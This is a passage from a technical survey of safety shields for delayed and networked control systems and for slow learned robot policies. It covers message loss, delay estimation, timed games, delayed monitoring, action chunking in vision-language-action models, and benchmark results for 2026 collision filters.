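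Few methods handle both delay and message loss. According to *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), safety studies of delayed systems generally assume that no messages are lost, while the studies it cites on message loss assume linear dynamics and no delay.

Lost commands also make the shield's stored queue differ from what the machine does. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, the shield sends full-braking commands for one second, and the car coasts whenever a command is missing. If half of the commands are lost, the car slows to 17.5 m/s, while the shield predicts 15 m/s. The car then needs about 8 m more to stop than predicted, and it has also travelled further during that second. The car should therefore report which commands it has carried out. Until the report arrives, the shield has to allow for each command having been either carried out or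 lost.

Sending messages more often reduces the harm from losing some of them. In *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019), a wireless controller kept a real pendulum upright even when the receivers discarded 75% of the messages at random. This worked partly because the interval between messages was short. Losing half of the messages at an interval of 20 ms is comparable to receiving all of them at 40 ms. Bursts of loss were harder to handle because the pendulum received no commands during a burst. Afterwards, the controller had to apply its maximum of 10 V, usually for one to two seconds, to bring the pendulum back. The experiment tested stability, which is a weaker requirement than staying inside a safe set.

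### Looking further ahead than the delay

Some shields don't need to know the delay. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel start from the condition that the margin $h$ may shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. If commands take effect $m$ steps late, the current command doesn't affect the next state, so checking that state doesn't show whether the command is good or bad. Their filter instead checks the state $\ell$ steps ahead, with $\ell > m$.

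For a linear plant $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, the filter assumes that the command $u_k$ stays constant for all $\ell$ steps. It predicts

$$\hat x_{k+\ell} = A^{\ell}x_k + \left(\sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}A^i\right)B\,u_k$$

and requires $h(\hat x_{k+\ell}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When the safety limits are linear, this condition is linear in the command, so a computer can quickly find the permitted command closest to the controller's proposal.

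The prediction wrongly assumes that the new command acts at once, ignoring the queue, and that it is then held constant, although the filter chooses a new command at every step. The paper acknowledges that this constant-input model isn't equivalent to the real system. It proves that a longer horizon lets the command influence the predicted margin, but it doesn't prove that the delayed plant stays safe.

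The first test uses a double integrator, an object whose acceleration is the command. The object should move to position 5 without exceeding a speed of 0.5, and each command takes effect one step late. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the filter violated a limit with a horizon of one step but satisfied all limits with a horizon of three.

A short calculation shows why. If $g = 0.5 - v$ is the spare speed, the filter permits an acceleration of at most

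$$u \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{\ell}.$$

At a horizon of one step, the limit is $0.4g$. If the object starts from rest and the controller always uses the full amount, the spare speed goes from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.02. The object overshoots the maximum speed because each command is based on a spare speed that has shrunk by the time the command acts. At a horizon of three steps, the limit is about $0.13g$, and the object approaches the maximum speed without passing it.

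The longer horizon helps mainly by making the filter gentler. A horizon longer than the delay is not always enough. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a horizon of two steps, the limit is again $0.4g$, and the object overshoots exactly as before. Designers therefore have to choose the horizon and $\gamma$ together, and they still need an upper bound on the delay to check their choice.

A second simulation used a two-rotor aircraft. The filter did not account for the time the aircraft needs to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, which acts like an unknown delay. With 5 ms time steps, a horizon of eight steps failed when horizontal and vertical movement were handled together, while horizons of 20 steps for horizontal movement and 80 for vertical movement kept the aircraft within its limits. There were no tests on hardware.

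### Estimating the delay during operation

A shield can also estimate the delay. If it commands braking and the car slows down 0.4 s later, the actuation delay is about 0.4 s. The difficulty is keeping the car safe until the estimate is right.

Kim and colleagues use a margin to handle uncertainty about the delay. Their filter estimates the delay, limits how wrong that estimate can be, and calculates the margin from that limit. The limit shrinks as data comes in, and the method ensures that the bound on the prediction error never grows. The estimate can be wrong without compromising safety, provided the true delay stays within the allowed range.

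Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle with a delay of 0.4 s, but the shield knows only that the delay is between 0.2 and 1 s. The shield has to command braking 60 m from the obstacle. Once it has narrowed the range to between 0.3 and 0.5 s, it can wait until 50 m. If it knew the delay exactly, it could wait until 48 m. The car is safe throughout and only loses some freedom at the start.

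*Safe Delay-Adaptive Control of Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems with Application in Vehicle Platooning* (2024) describes a least-squares estimator that can find an unknown delay exactly in finite time. According to the paper, earlier controllers that adapt to a delay did not address safety.

No estimator can determine the delay from constant commands, because the car moves the same way whatever the delay is. After an hour of cruising at a steady speed, the estimate of a car's brake delay may be no better than it was at the start, and the first useful measurement may come during an emergency stop. Designers could add small test commands or keep the full margin until the brakes have been used.

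Narrowing the range without ever widening it also works only if the delay is constant. If a network switches to a slower route, the true delay can leave the narrowed range. The shield would then need a rule that widens the range again before the slower messages cause harm.

### Scheduling actions in continuous time

Safety games divide time into steps, but a varying delay rarely lasts a whole number of them. Larsen and Zimmermann study games in continuous time, in which an action happens a known time after the controller schedules it, while the environment keeps moving.

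The example is a conveyor belt built from Lego. A box passes four stations (On, Hole, Paint and Piston) and spends 8 to 10 s at each. The controller has to kick the box off the belt at Piston. A kick at any earlier station is an error, and without a kick the box runs off the end. The controller can schedule a kick either 13 or 22 s ahead, and must wait at least 8 s between scheduling decisions.

A box reaches Piston 16 to 20 s after arriving at Hole and leaves Piston 24 to 30 s after arriving at Hole. It is therefore certain to be at Piston from 20 to 24 s after arriving at Hole, so a kick scheduled 22 s ahead succeeds. The controller can also wait until the box arrives at Paint. The box is then certain to be at Piston from 10 to 16 s later, so a kick scheduled 13 s ahead succeeds.

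These intervals also show how much variation in the delay the controller could tolerate. The 22 s kick can come up to 2 s early or late, and the 13 s kick up to 3 s. The 13 s kick has more room for error because it is decided later, on fresher information.

If a box may spend anywhere from 6 to 10 s at each station, no strategy works. The box may reach Piston as late as 20 s after arriving at Hole, or leave it as early as 18 s after, so there is no time after that arrival when it is certain to be at Piston. It is certain to be there from 10 to 12 s after arriving at Paint, but with a 13 s delay, even a kick commanded on that arrival comes too late, whereas a delay of 11 s would have worked.

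Larsen and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can solve all games of this kind if the number of pending actions is unlimited, because the queue can then serve as unlimited memory. Their proof uses the numbers of pending actions of two types as two counters. The controller maintains a counter by rescheduling each action when it comes due, adds one by scheduling an extra action, and subtracts one by not rescheduling an action. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that solved every game could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. The proof needs only a single delay of one time unit, because in continuous time any number of actions fits into one unit.

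The problem becomes solvable if the number of pending actions is limited. Larsen and Zimmermann add one clock for each possible pending action, which turns the game into an ordinary timed game that existing software such as UPPAAL can solve. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, while the best known lower bound is exponential.

Real machines usually have such a limit, because they need some time between commands. If the longest delay is $D$, each cycle of the controller takes at least $T$ and it schedules at most $S$ actions per cycle, no more than

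$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{D}{T} \right\rceil + 1\right)S$$

actions can be pending. For the conveyor belt, with $D = 22$ s, $T = 8$ s and $S = 1$, the limit is four. A car with a delay of 1 s and a command every 0.1 s would have a limit of eleven.

### Judging events that have not arrived yet

A monitor that checks timing rules has to work out when events actually happened. *Monitoring Real-Time Systems under Parametric Delay* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) splits the delay into a constant part, the latency, and a part that varies from message to message, the jitter. The monitor is given only limits on both. It returns one of three verdicts: the system has satisfied the rule, the system has violated it, or there isn't enough information yet to decide.

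Suppose a valve must close within the first 10 ms, and a pump must not start within the first 20 ms. The monitor receives the message about the valve at 17.3 ms and the one about the pump at 27.1 ms. The valve was on time only if its message took at least 7.3 ms. The pump started late enough only if its message took less than 7.1 ms. Both can be true only if the two delays differ by more than 0.2 ms. If the jitter is smaller than that, the system must have broken at least one of these requirements, even if the latency is unknown.

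If the jitter can reach 0.3 ms and the latency is between 4.5 and 8 ms, the monitor cannot tell whether the system obeyed the rule. The system may have obeyed it if the latency is between 7 and 7.1 ms, and certainly broke it otherwise. The monitor reports this range instead of only "unknown".

With latency $\delta$ and jitter of up to $\varepsilon$, a monitor at time $t$ has received every event from before $t - (\delta+\varepsilon)$. Any number of later events may still be on their way, so the monitor can't list all the possibilities. Fränzle and colleagues avoid this by having the monitor treat everything after $t - (\delta+\varepsilon)$ as the future, since a definite verdict has to hold for every possible future anyway.

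Waiting doesn't always reveal whether a requirement was met. If a valve must close within 10 ms, the message that it closed arrives at 15 ms, and the latency may be anything from 0 to 10 ms, then the valve closed somewhere between 5 and 15 ms, and the verdict remains inconclusive however long the monitor waits. A shield can't wait anyway, so it should treat an inconclusive verdict as a possible violation.

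In a test with six rules and 10,000 events from a simulated gear controller, the monitor took at most about 1.1 ms to reach a verdict, compared with 0.1 ms for a monitor that assumed no delay. But the number of cases it had to track rose steadily, from 39 after 1,000 events to 266 after 10,000, so it could become too slow on a long drive. The other monitor never had to track more than 12. The method also assumes that jitter doesn't change the order of events. Allowing for reordering would mean checking every possible order, which Fränzle and colleagues expect to slow the monitor severely.

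### When the delay exceeds its limit

None of these guarantees holds if a message takes longer than the assumed maximum. If the example car's shield allows for a delay of 1 s but the brakes respond after 1.5 s, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s, the same speed as when a 0.5 s delay was ignored in the first braking example.

The shield detects an overdue sensor reading from the time stamps. It can then start a fallback that needs no new readings, such as braking to a stop. For this to work, the shield must allow an action only if the fallback would still be safe afterwards.

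If a command is overdue, the shield can't help, because its next command would travel over the same slow link, so the fallback has to be on the car itself. Each command can carry the time it should take effect, and the car can brake fully whenever the command for the current moment is missing. The shield approves a command only if full braking afterwards would still avoid the obstacle, so the car stops in time however late the next command is. The guarantee then depends on the car's own clock and brakes instead of the network.

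Such a fallback also lets designers assume a shorter maximum delay. Suppose 99.9% of commands arrive within 0.3 s, and the rest take up to 2 s. The car must start braking 80 m from the obstacle if the assumed maximum is 2 s, but can wait until 46 m if it is 0.3 s. At ten commands a second, about one command every 100 s would then arrive late. If the next command is on time, the car brakes for 0.1 s and slows by 0.5 m/s.

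Stopping is not safe for every machine. A car that brakes fully on a motorway may be hit from behind, and a balancing robot falls over if its motors stop. Such machines need a local controller, with its own sensors, to keep them safe until messages resume. *Where to Put Safety?* (2026) studies where in a networked control system the safety filter should run. A filter on the machine avoids the network delay, but it may lack information that a remote computer has, such as the position of a car around a corner. The full shield could run remotely, with a simpler one on the machine that takes over when remote commands are late.

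## What happens when the learned controller is itself slow?

A learned controller can delay a robot's commands even without a network between them, because the newest ones take many control steps to run. These include vision-language-action models such as π0.5, which worked from camera images and written instructions in the robot-alarm tests. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 243 ms for one run of π0.5 on a robot that needed a new command every 50 ms.

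To keep up, such a policy issues a batch of actions, called an action chunk, from each observation. π0.5 issued eight actions at a time in that test. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), one run of the policy took about 170 ms and produced 60 actions, enough for 2 s of movement. The robot has enough actions, but they are based on old images.

### The timeline of a batch

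In the simplest scheme, the robot carries out a batch of actions, then stops until the next batch is ready. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) measured 500 ms to carry out ten actions and 177 ms to compute the next batch, so the arm would stand still for about a quarter of the time.

The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the policy computes the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. Suppose a control step lasts 50 ms, inference takes four steps, each batch has ten actions, and the policy starts a new batch every five steps:

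| Step | Time | Policy | Action the robot carries out | Age of the image behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | Receives image A | From the previous batch | 250 ms |
| 4 | 200 ms | Finishes batch A | Batch A, for step 4 | 200 ms |
| 5 | 250 ms | Receives image B | Batch A, for step 5 | 250 ms |
| 8 | 400 ms | Still computing | Batch A, for step 8 | 400 ms |
| 9 | 450 ms | Finishes batch B | Batch B, for step 9 | 200 ms |
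| 10 | 500 ms | Receives image C | Batch B, for step 10 | 250 ms |
| 14 | 700 ms | Finishes batch C | Batch C, for step 14 | 200 ms |

Each action is meant for a particular step. Batch A arrives after its first four steps have passed, so the robot discards those four actions. The previous batch supplies the actions for those steps, as *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) explains.

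*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) gives the condition for running without pauses. If inference takes $d$ steps, a batch has $H$ actions and the policy starts a new batch every $e$ steps, then

$$d \le e \le H-d.$$

The first inequality holds because the policy can compute only one batch at a time, and the second because the old batch must last until the new one arrives. A batch therefore needs at least $2d$ actions. The example meets the condition, since $4 \le 5 \le 6$. The π0.5 set-up of Park and colleagues fails it, because inference takes five steps and a batch would need ten actions, but it has eight. Park and colleagues divide the 243 ms by the eight actions and get about 30 ms per step. That average is well within the control period, but a robot that discarded outdated actions would still run out of actions before the next batch arrived.

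### What a shield can still change

While the policy computes batch B, it can no longer change the actions left in batch A. A shield placed between the batch and the motors can still replace any of those actions, because an action is not committed until the shield sends it to the motors.

Suppose a person's hand, moving at 1 m/s, enters the arm's path just after image B. The next table leaves out the shield's computing time and the motors' delay.

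| What responds to the hand | First step at which the arm's motion can change | Distance the hand has moved |
|---|---|---|
| A shield that checks every action | Step 6 | 5 cm |
| A shield that checks whole batches | Step 9 | 20 cm |
| The policy without a shield | Step 14 | 45 cm |

The policy reacts so late because image B doesn't show the hand. Image C does, but the policy needs four more steps to turn it into actions. The batch shield can act at step 9 only if it takes a fresh sensor reading then, rather than relying on image B. Once the shield has passed a batch, it cannot change the actions in that batch, so they are fully committed. If the hand had appeared just after step 9, the batch shield could not have acted until step 14.

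*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a filter of this second kind. At each batch boundary, it adjusts all the actions in the new batch together so that the planned movement keeps its distance from obstacles. In a test on a real robot, the arm detoured around a bottle and completed its task. Checking a whole batch lets the filter start a detour early and suits obstacles that stay where they are. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, argue that checking only batches responds poorly to obstacles entering the workspace, and therefore enforce safety on individual actions. A robot could use both checks, planning the detour with the batch check and handling whatever appears later with the check on every action. In *Physical AI*, each batch also gets a time-limited "validity lease", and the robot withholds an expired batch unless a new check approves it.

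A slow policy does not lengthen the delay window of a shield that checks every action. That window includes the shield's own sensing delay, its computing time and the actuation delay, but not the policy's 243 ms inference time, because the shield checks the proposed action against its own, newer readings. An old proposal is more likely to be unsafe, so the shield will intervene more often, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the proposal's age. This advantage disappears if the shield runs on the same remote computer as the policy and sends whole batches of actions to the robot.

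### Smoother batches are not safer batches

Most research on asynchronous execution is about making the robot's movements smooth and successful. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes two problems. Consecutive batches may not join up, and the actions within a batch may not fit together. If batch A takes the arm around the left of a cup and batch B takes it around the right, the arm could jerk from one path to the other at step 9.

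Real-Time Chunking, the method in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), computes each new batch of actions in the background and steers it towards the end of the old one. It predicts the next inference delay cautiously from recent delays and switches to the new batch as soon as it is ready. In its experiments, *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* instead keeps the delay constant by adding idle time until eight steps have passed, much as buffers do for network messages.

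Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, borrow the mathematics of control barrier functions for the same purpose. Their policies start from random numbers and refine them into a batch over several rounds. During this refinement, the method reduces the weighted difference between the new actions $a_i$ and the old batch's actions $\bar a_i$ for the same steps:

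$$E = \tfrac12 \sum_i w_i \,\|a_i-\bar a_i\|^2.$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the first $d$ actions, falls gradually for the next few, and is 0 for the rest. The start of the new batch then matches what the robot is already doing, and the later actions can follow the new image.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 12 fast simulated tasks, such as throwing, catching and balancing. When the robot simply switched between batches, its success rate fell from 91.5% without delay to 49.0% with a four-step delay. At that delay, Real-Time Chunking reached 61.4% and the new method 68.3%. On slower kitchen tasks with a policy called GR00T, simple switching succeeded 68% to 70% of the time at delays of one to three steps, so the harm from delay depends on how quickly the situation changes.

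The "barrier" here keeps consecutive batches consistent and does not address collisions, so a robot using such a method still needs a shield. The method could even make the robot less safe for a few steps. If a hand appears between two images, the method pulls the start of the new batch towards a plan made before the hand was there.

Starting a new batch more often would shorten the policy's reaction time, but each switch can disturb the movement. *React When You Need To* (2026) proposes varying the interval, with long gaps while little changes and a new batch soon after a significant change.

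### Four filters tested in 2026

Three of the filters below guard π0.5. The fourth guards simple scripted controllers, but it accepts safety rules in ordinary language and processes camera images with part of π0.5. Three of the four simulated tests used the SafeLIBERO benchmark or scenes from it, in which a robot arm handles household objects with obstacles in the way.

A robot arm has to touch some objects and avoid others. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model to tell them apart, but it was so slow that they could run it only once, at the start. Park and colleagues found that a few of the policy's own attention heads, the parts of the network that weight different regions of the image, reliably indicate the object the arm is about to handle. Their attention-guided filter reads one of these heads, which takes 0.8 ms, and treats all other objects as obstacles. It updates their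 positions at every step and uses a control barrier function to keep the gripper away from them.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to the benchmark. Each obstacle travelled between two points in 1.5 s, and each task ran 50 times. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter and 27% with one. A second filter, which took the obstacles' exact starting positions from the simulator but never updated them, still allowed collisions in 71%. When the obstacles stayed still, the second filter did better than the first, with collisions in 21% of runs against 27%. Using old positions therefore removed nearly all the protection when the obstacles moved.

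The VLPSA filter maps the space around the robot, then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. It uses this function as a control barrier function for the whole arm and any object the gripper holds. In 1,600 simulated runs, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2% and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. Without protection for held objects, only 76.7% of runs were collision-free.

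An earlier filter that guards only the gripper avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs but completed more tasks (68.1%). VLPSA prevented many more collisions but often left the robot unable to finish, so the two filters had similar shares of runs that were both successful and free of collisions (52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for the earlier filter). All the obstacles in this test stood still, so the 91.2% figure is weak evidence of how VLPSA performs under delay. The evidence with moving obstacles comes from a trial on a real arm, which completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The safety function stayed positive throughout.

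Agarwal's multi-link filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm against one moving hazard. It fits an ellipsoid around the hazard at the start and shifts it every five steps by following points in the camera image. The simulated test covered one condition with a still hazard and five with a hazard moving at 50 mm/s, with 624 runs each. Collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and task success changed little, from 62.9% to 61.4%. The test counts a collision whenever the hazard shifts more than 1 mm from where it should be. If only recorded contacts with the robot count, the rates are 53.9% and 13.2%. On a small real arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 runs to 3 in 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

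In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, a trained network scores each proposed action under a rule such as "avoid the milk box". The test used 50 scenes per task. When the filter used camera images, collisions in a block-moving task fell from 76% to 46%, but success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

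| Filter | Obstacles | Collisions, without and with the filter | Task success, without and with the filter | Obstacle position used in the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76%, 27% | 69%, 69% | Latest camera frame |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 77%, 9% | 49%, 56% | Latest map |
| Agarwal | Moving and still | 66%, 27% | 63%, 61% | Latest tracked position |
| Language-conditioned filter, moving a block | Still | 76%, 46% | 100%, 40% | Latest images |

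The tests differ in their tasks and in what counts as a collision, so the table can't rank the filters.

None of the four predicts where obstacles will be when the checked action takes effect. Wilkinson and colleagues include a term for how fast the safety function is changing, but their filter applies it to the most recent map, which they acknowledge is late to show fast-moving obstacles. Agarwal states that the filter doesn't account for movement between updates and suggests adding an explicit term for the hazard's velocity.

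### How old can an obstacle's position be?

Agarwal also varied how often the filter updated the hazard's position. With updates every 1 to 20 steps, the collision rate stayed between 22.8% and 24.8%. It rose to 28.4% with updates every 40 steps and 30.0% with updates every 80, close to the 30.3% for a filter that never updated the position.

A delay of 20 steps (1 s) added little to the error here because the hazard moved only 50 mm in that time, and the tracker's position was already wrong by about 50 mm however often it updated. This result does not show that a one-second delay is harmless in general.

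A second test suggests how a faster obstacle would affect the filter. Agarwal placed stationary hazards away from the position stored in the filter. With an offset of 25 mm, the filter kept 82% of its benefit, measured by the collisions it prevented, but at 50 mm it kept only 28%. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 50 mm in one 50 ms control step, so even a filter that updates at every step may need to predict people's movements or keep a margin for those it cannot predict.

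### A correction disturbs the rest of the batch

Later actions in a batch depend on earlier ones. Suppose the policy plans to move forward eight times, 1 cm each time, and then close the gripper. If the shield cancels two of the movements because a hand is in the way, the gripper closes 2 cm short of the object. The policy cannot correct this until it has processed a new image.

Wilkinson and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the batch as a path through space rather than a list of separate movements. Their filter follows the path as closely as safety allows and returns to it when the obstacle has gone. This doesn't help when the path leads somewhere the filter blocks. Some of VLPSA's failures began when the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then reached for an object that the filter kept it from touching. Agarwal proposes giving the policy information about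 the shield's corrections so that it can plan around them.

Like a predictor, a method that aligns each new batch with the old one must use the commands that the shield actually sent.

### The time budget

Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, write the basic timing condition as

$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}}.$$

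Their subject is telecommunication networks, but the condition also applies to robots. With π0.5, the decision alone takes 243 ms and the control period is 50 ms, so the policy cannot compute a new decision within each step. If it computes decisions in batches in the background, the decision for the current step is already in memory, and only the check and its enforcement have to fit into the period.

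| Filter | Time for one check | Control period |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 49.3 ms, of which 11.4 ms for the safety optimization | 50 ms |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 1.4 ms for the optimization, 8.5 ms including a new safety function | 6.7 ms for the filter, 25 ms for the map |
| Agarwal | 2.2 ms, plus 3.6 ms at every fifth step for tracking | 50 ms |
| Language-conditioned filter, fast mode | 43 ms | 50 ms |
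| Language-conditioned filter, careful mode | About 220 ms | 50 ms |

The safety optimization is rarely the bottleneck. In Park and colleagues' system, detecting objects in the image and measuring their distance takes most of the time. In the language-conditioned filter's fast mode, encoding the images and the rule takes 42 of the 43 ms.

An average is also not enough to show that a filter will finish in time. Park and colleagues report a mean of 49.3 ms, which leaves 0.7 ms of the 50 ms for everything else, and a filter with that mean could exceed 50 ms on many steps. They also ran the policy on a separate graphics processor, so a robot with only one would have less time. Agarwal's figures are more useful for setting a time budget because 99% of checks took no longer than the times reported.

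More detail can make a shield less accurate if the detail takes too long to compute. Wilkinson and colleagues needed 262 ms to process a map of the whole workspace at a resolution of 1 cm. A hand moving at 1 m/s would travel 26 cm in that time, far more than the precision gained. They therefore combine a 3 cm map of the whole workspace with a 1 cm map of the area around the task, which takes 8.5 ms.

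### A mobile network with a seven-second loop

Slow control loops also exist outside robotics. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) studies two programs that manage the capacity of a mobile network. One gives a group of users more capacity when their data arrives too late, and the other reduces total capacity to save energy. Each works as intended on its own, but together they can conflict. Both programs were simple and rule-based, and the radio link was simulated.

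A checking program, the arbiter, approves or rejects each change, and its computing time was negligible. The whole loop took about 7 s. By Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's figures, the largest part was the 5 s between decisions, and collecting measurements added about 1 s. They call enforcement the bottleneck, but enforcing an approved change took a median of 265 ms, less than 4% of the total, so faster enforcement would hardly shorten the loop.

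With such a delay, a program may repeat a change because the measurements don't yet show the effect of the first one. The arbiter therefore blocks further changes to a setting for 8 s after each change, so that every new decision uses measurements that reflect all earlier changes to that setting. Unlike predictor feedback, this rule requires waiting for earlier changes to take full effect, which is practical for a network but not for a moving car.

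Over five runs per arrangement, the arbiter reduced the swings in total capacity from 8.4 units to 0.4. The share of time that the second group of users received too little capacity fell from 40% to 0.3%. The first group's data arrived late more often, 93% of the time instead of 85%, although it was late 83% of the time even with no programs running. The waiting rule probably contributed little directly. The arbiter rejected 548 changes, 537 because they would have promised more capacity than the network had and only 11 because they came too soon.

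### When the check overruns

If the shield has not finished when the next command is due, the worst choice is to send the unchecked action. Only actions whose checks finish within the control period would then be checked, and the slowest checks may well occur in crowded scenes, where the shield matters most. In the related case where the optimization finds no permitted command, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action, while the filter of Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop.

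A shield should have a safe command ready before each check begins, and replace it with the check's result only if that result arrives in time. For a robot arm, the safe command might be to slow down and stop. As with late network messages, the shield must have checked in advance that this fallback would be safe.

The shield cannot reliably enforce its own deadline, because the fault that delays the check may also delay the fallback. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, de Niz (2020) assigns this job to a separate timer, which runs in a small, verified and protected part of the software. If the main program misses its deadline, the timer triggers a safe action. To leave time for that action, the check must finish by $D - R$, where $D$ is when the command is due and $R$ is the longest the fallback can take. With $D = 50$ ms and $R = 2$ ms, the limit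 is 48 ms, and the check of Park and colleagues takes longer than that on average.

A result that arrives late is no longer reliable, even if it was correct for the moment the check began. Belter and Głąbowski make the general point that a decision can be valid at one time and invalid later without any error in the model. The shield should therefore discard the late result or recheck the action with current readings.

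If overruns are common, the designers have to change the check. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running a quick check before every action and a deeper analysis in the background, whose results improve later checks. The language-conditioned filter already has a quick mode, which directly uses the action that a second trained network scores as safest. In the camera-based tests, the quick mode had slightly fewer collisions than the careful mode (44% versus 46% when moving a block, and 66% versus 72% when wiping), but it succeeded less often at stacking three blocks (33% versus 52%).

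Another way to use a slow check is to start it early, which is possible with batches because the shield has the proposed actions several steps in advance. A check that takes 220 ms could start five steps before its action is due. The shield would have to predict the state of the robot and its surroundings five steps ahead and run up to five checks at once. It would also need a fast check just before each action, in case something entered the robot's path after the slow check began.
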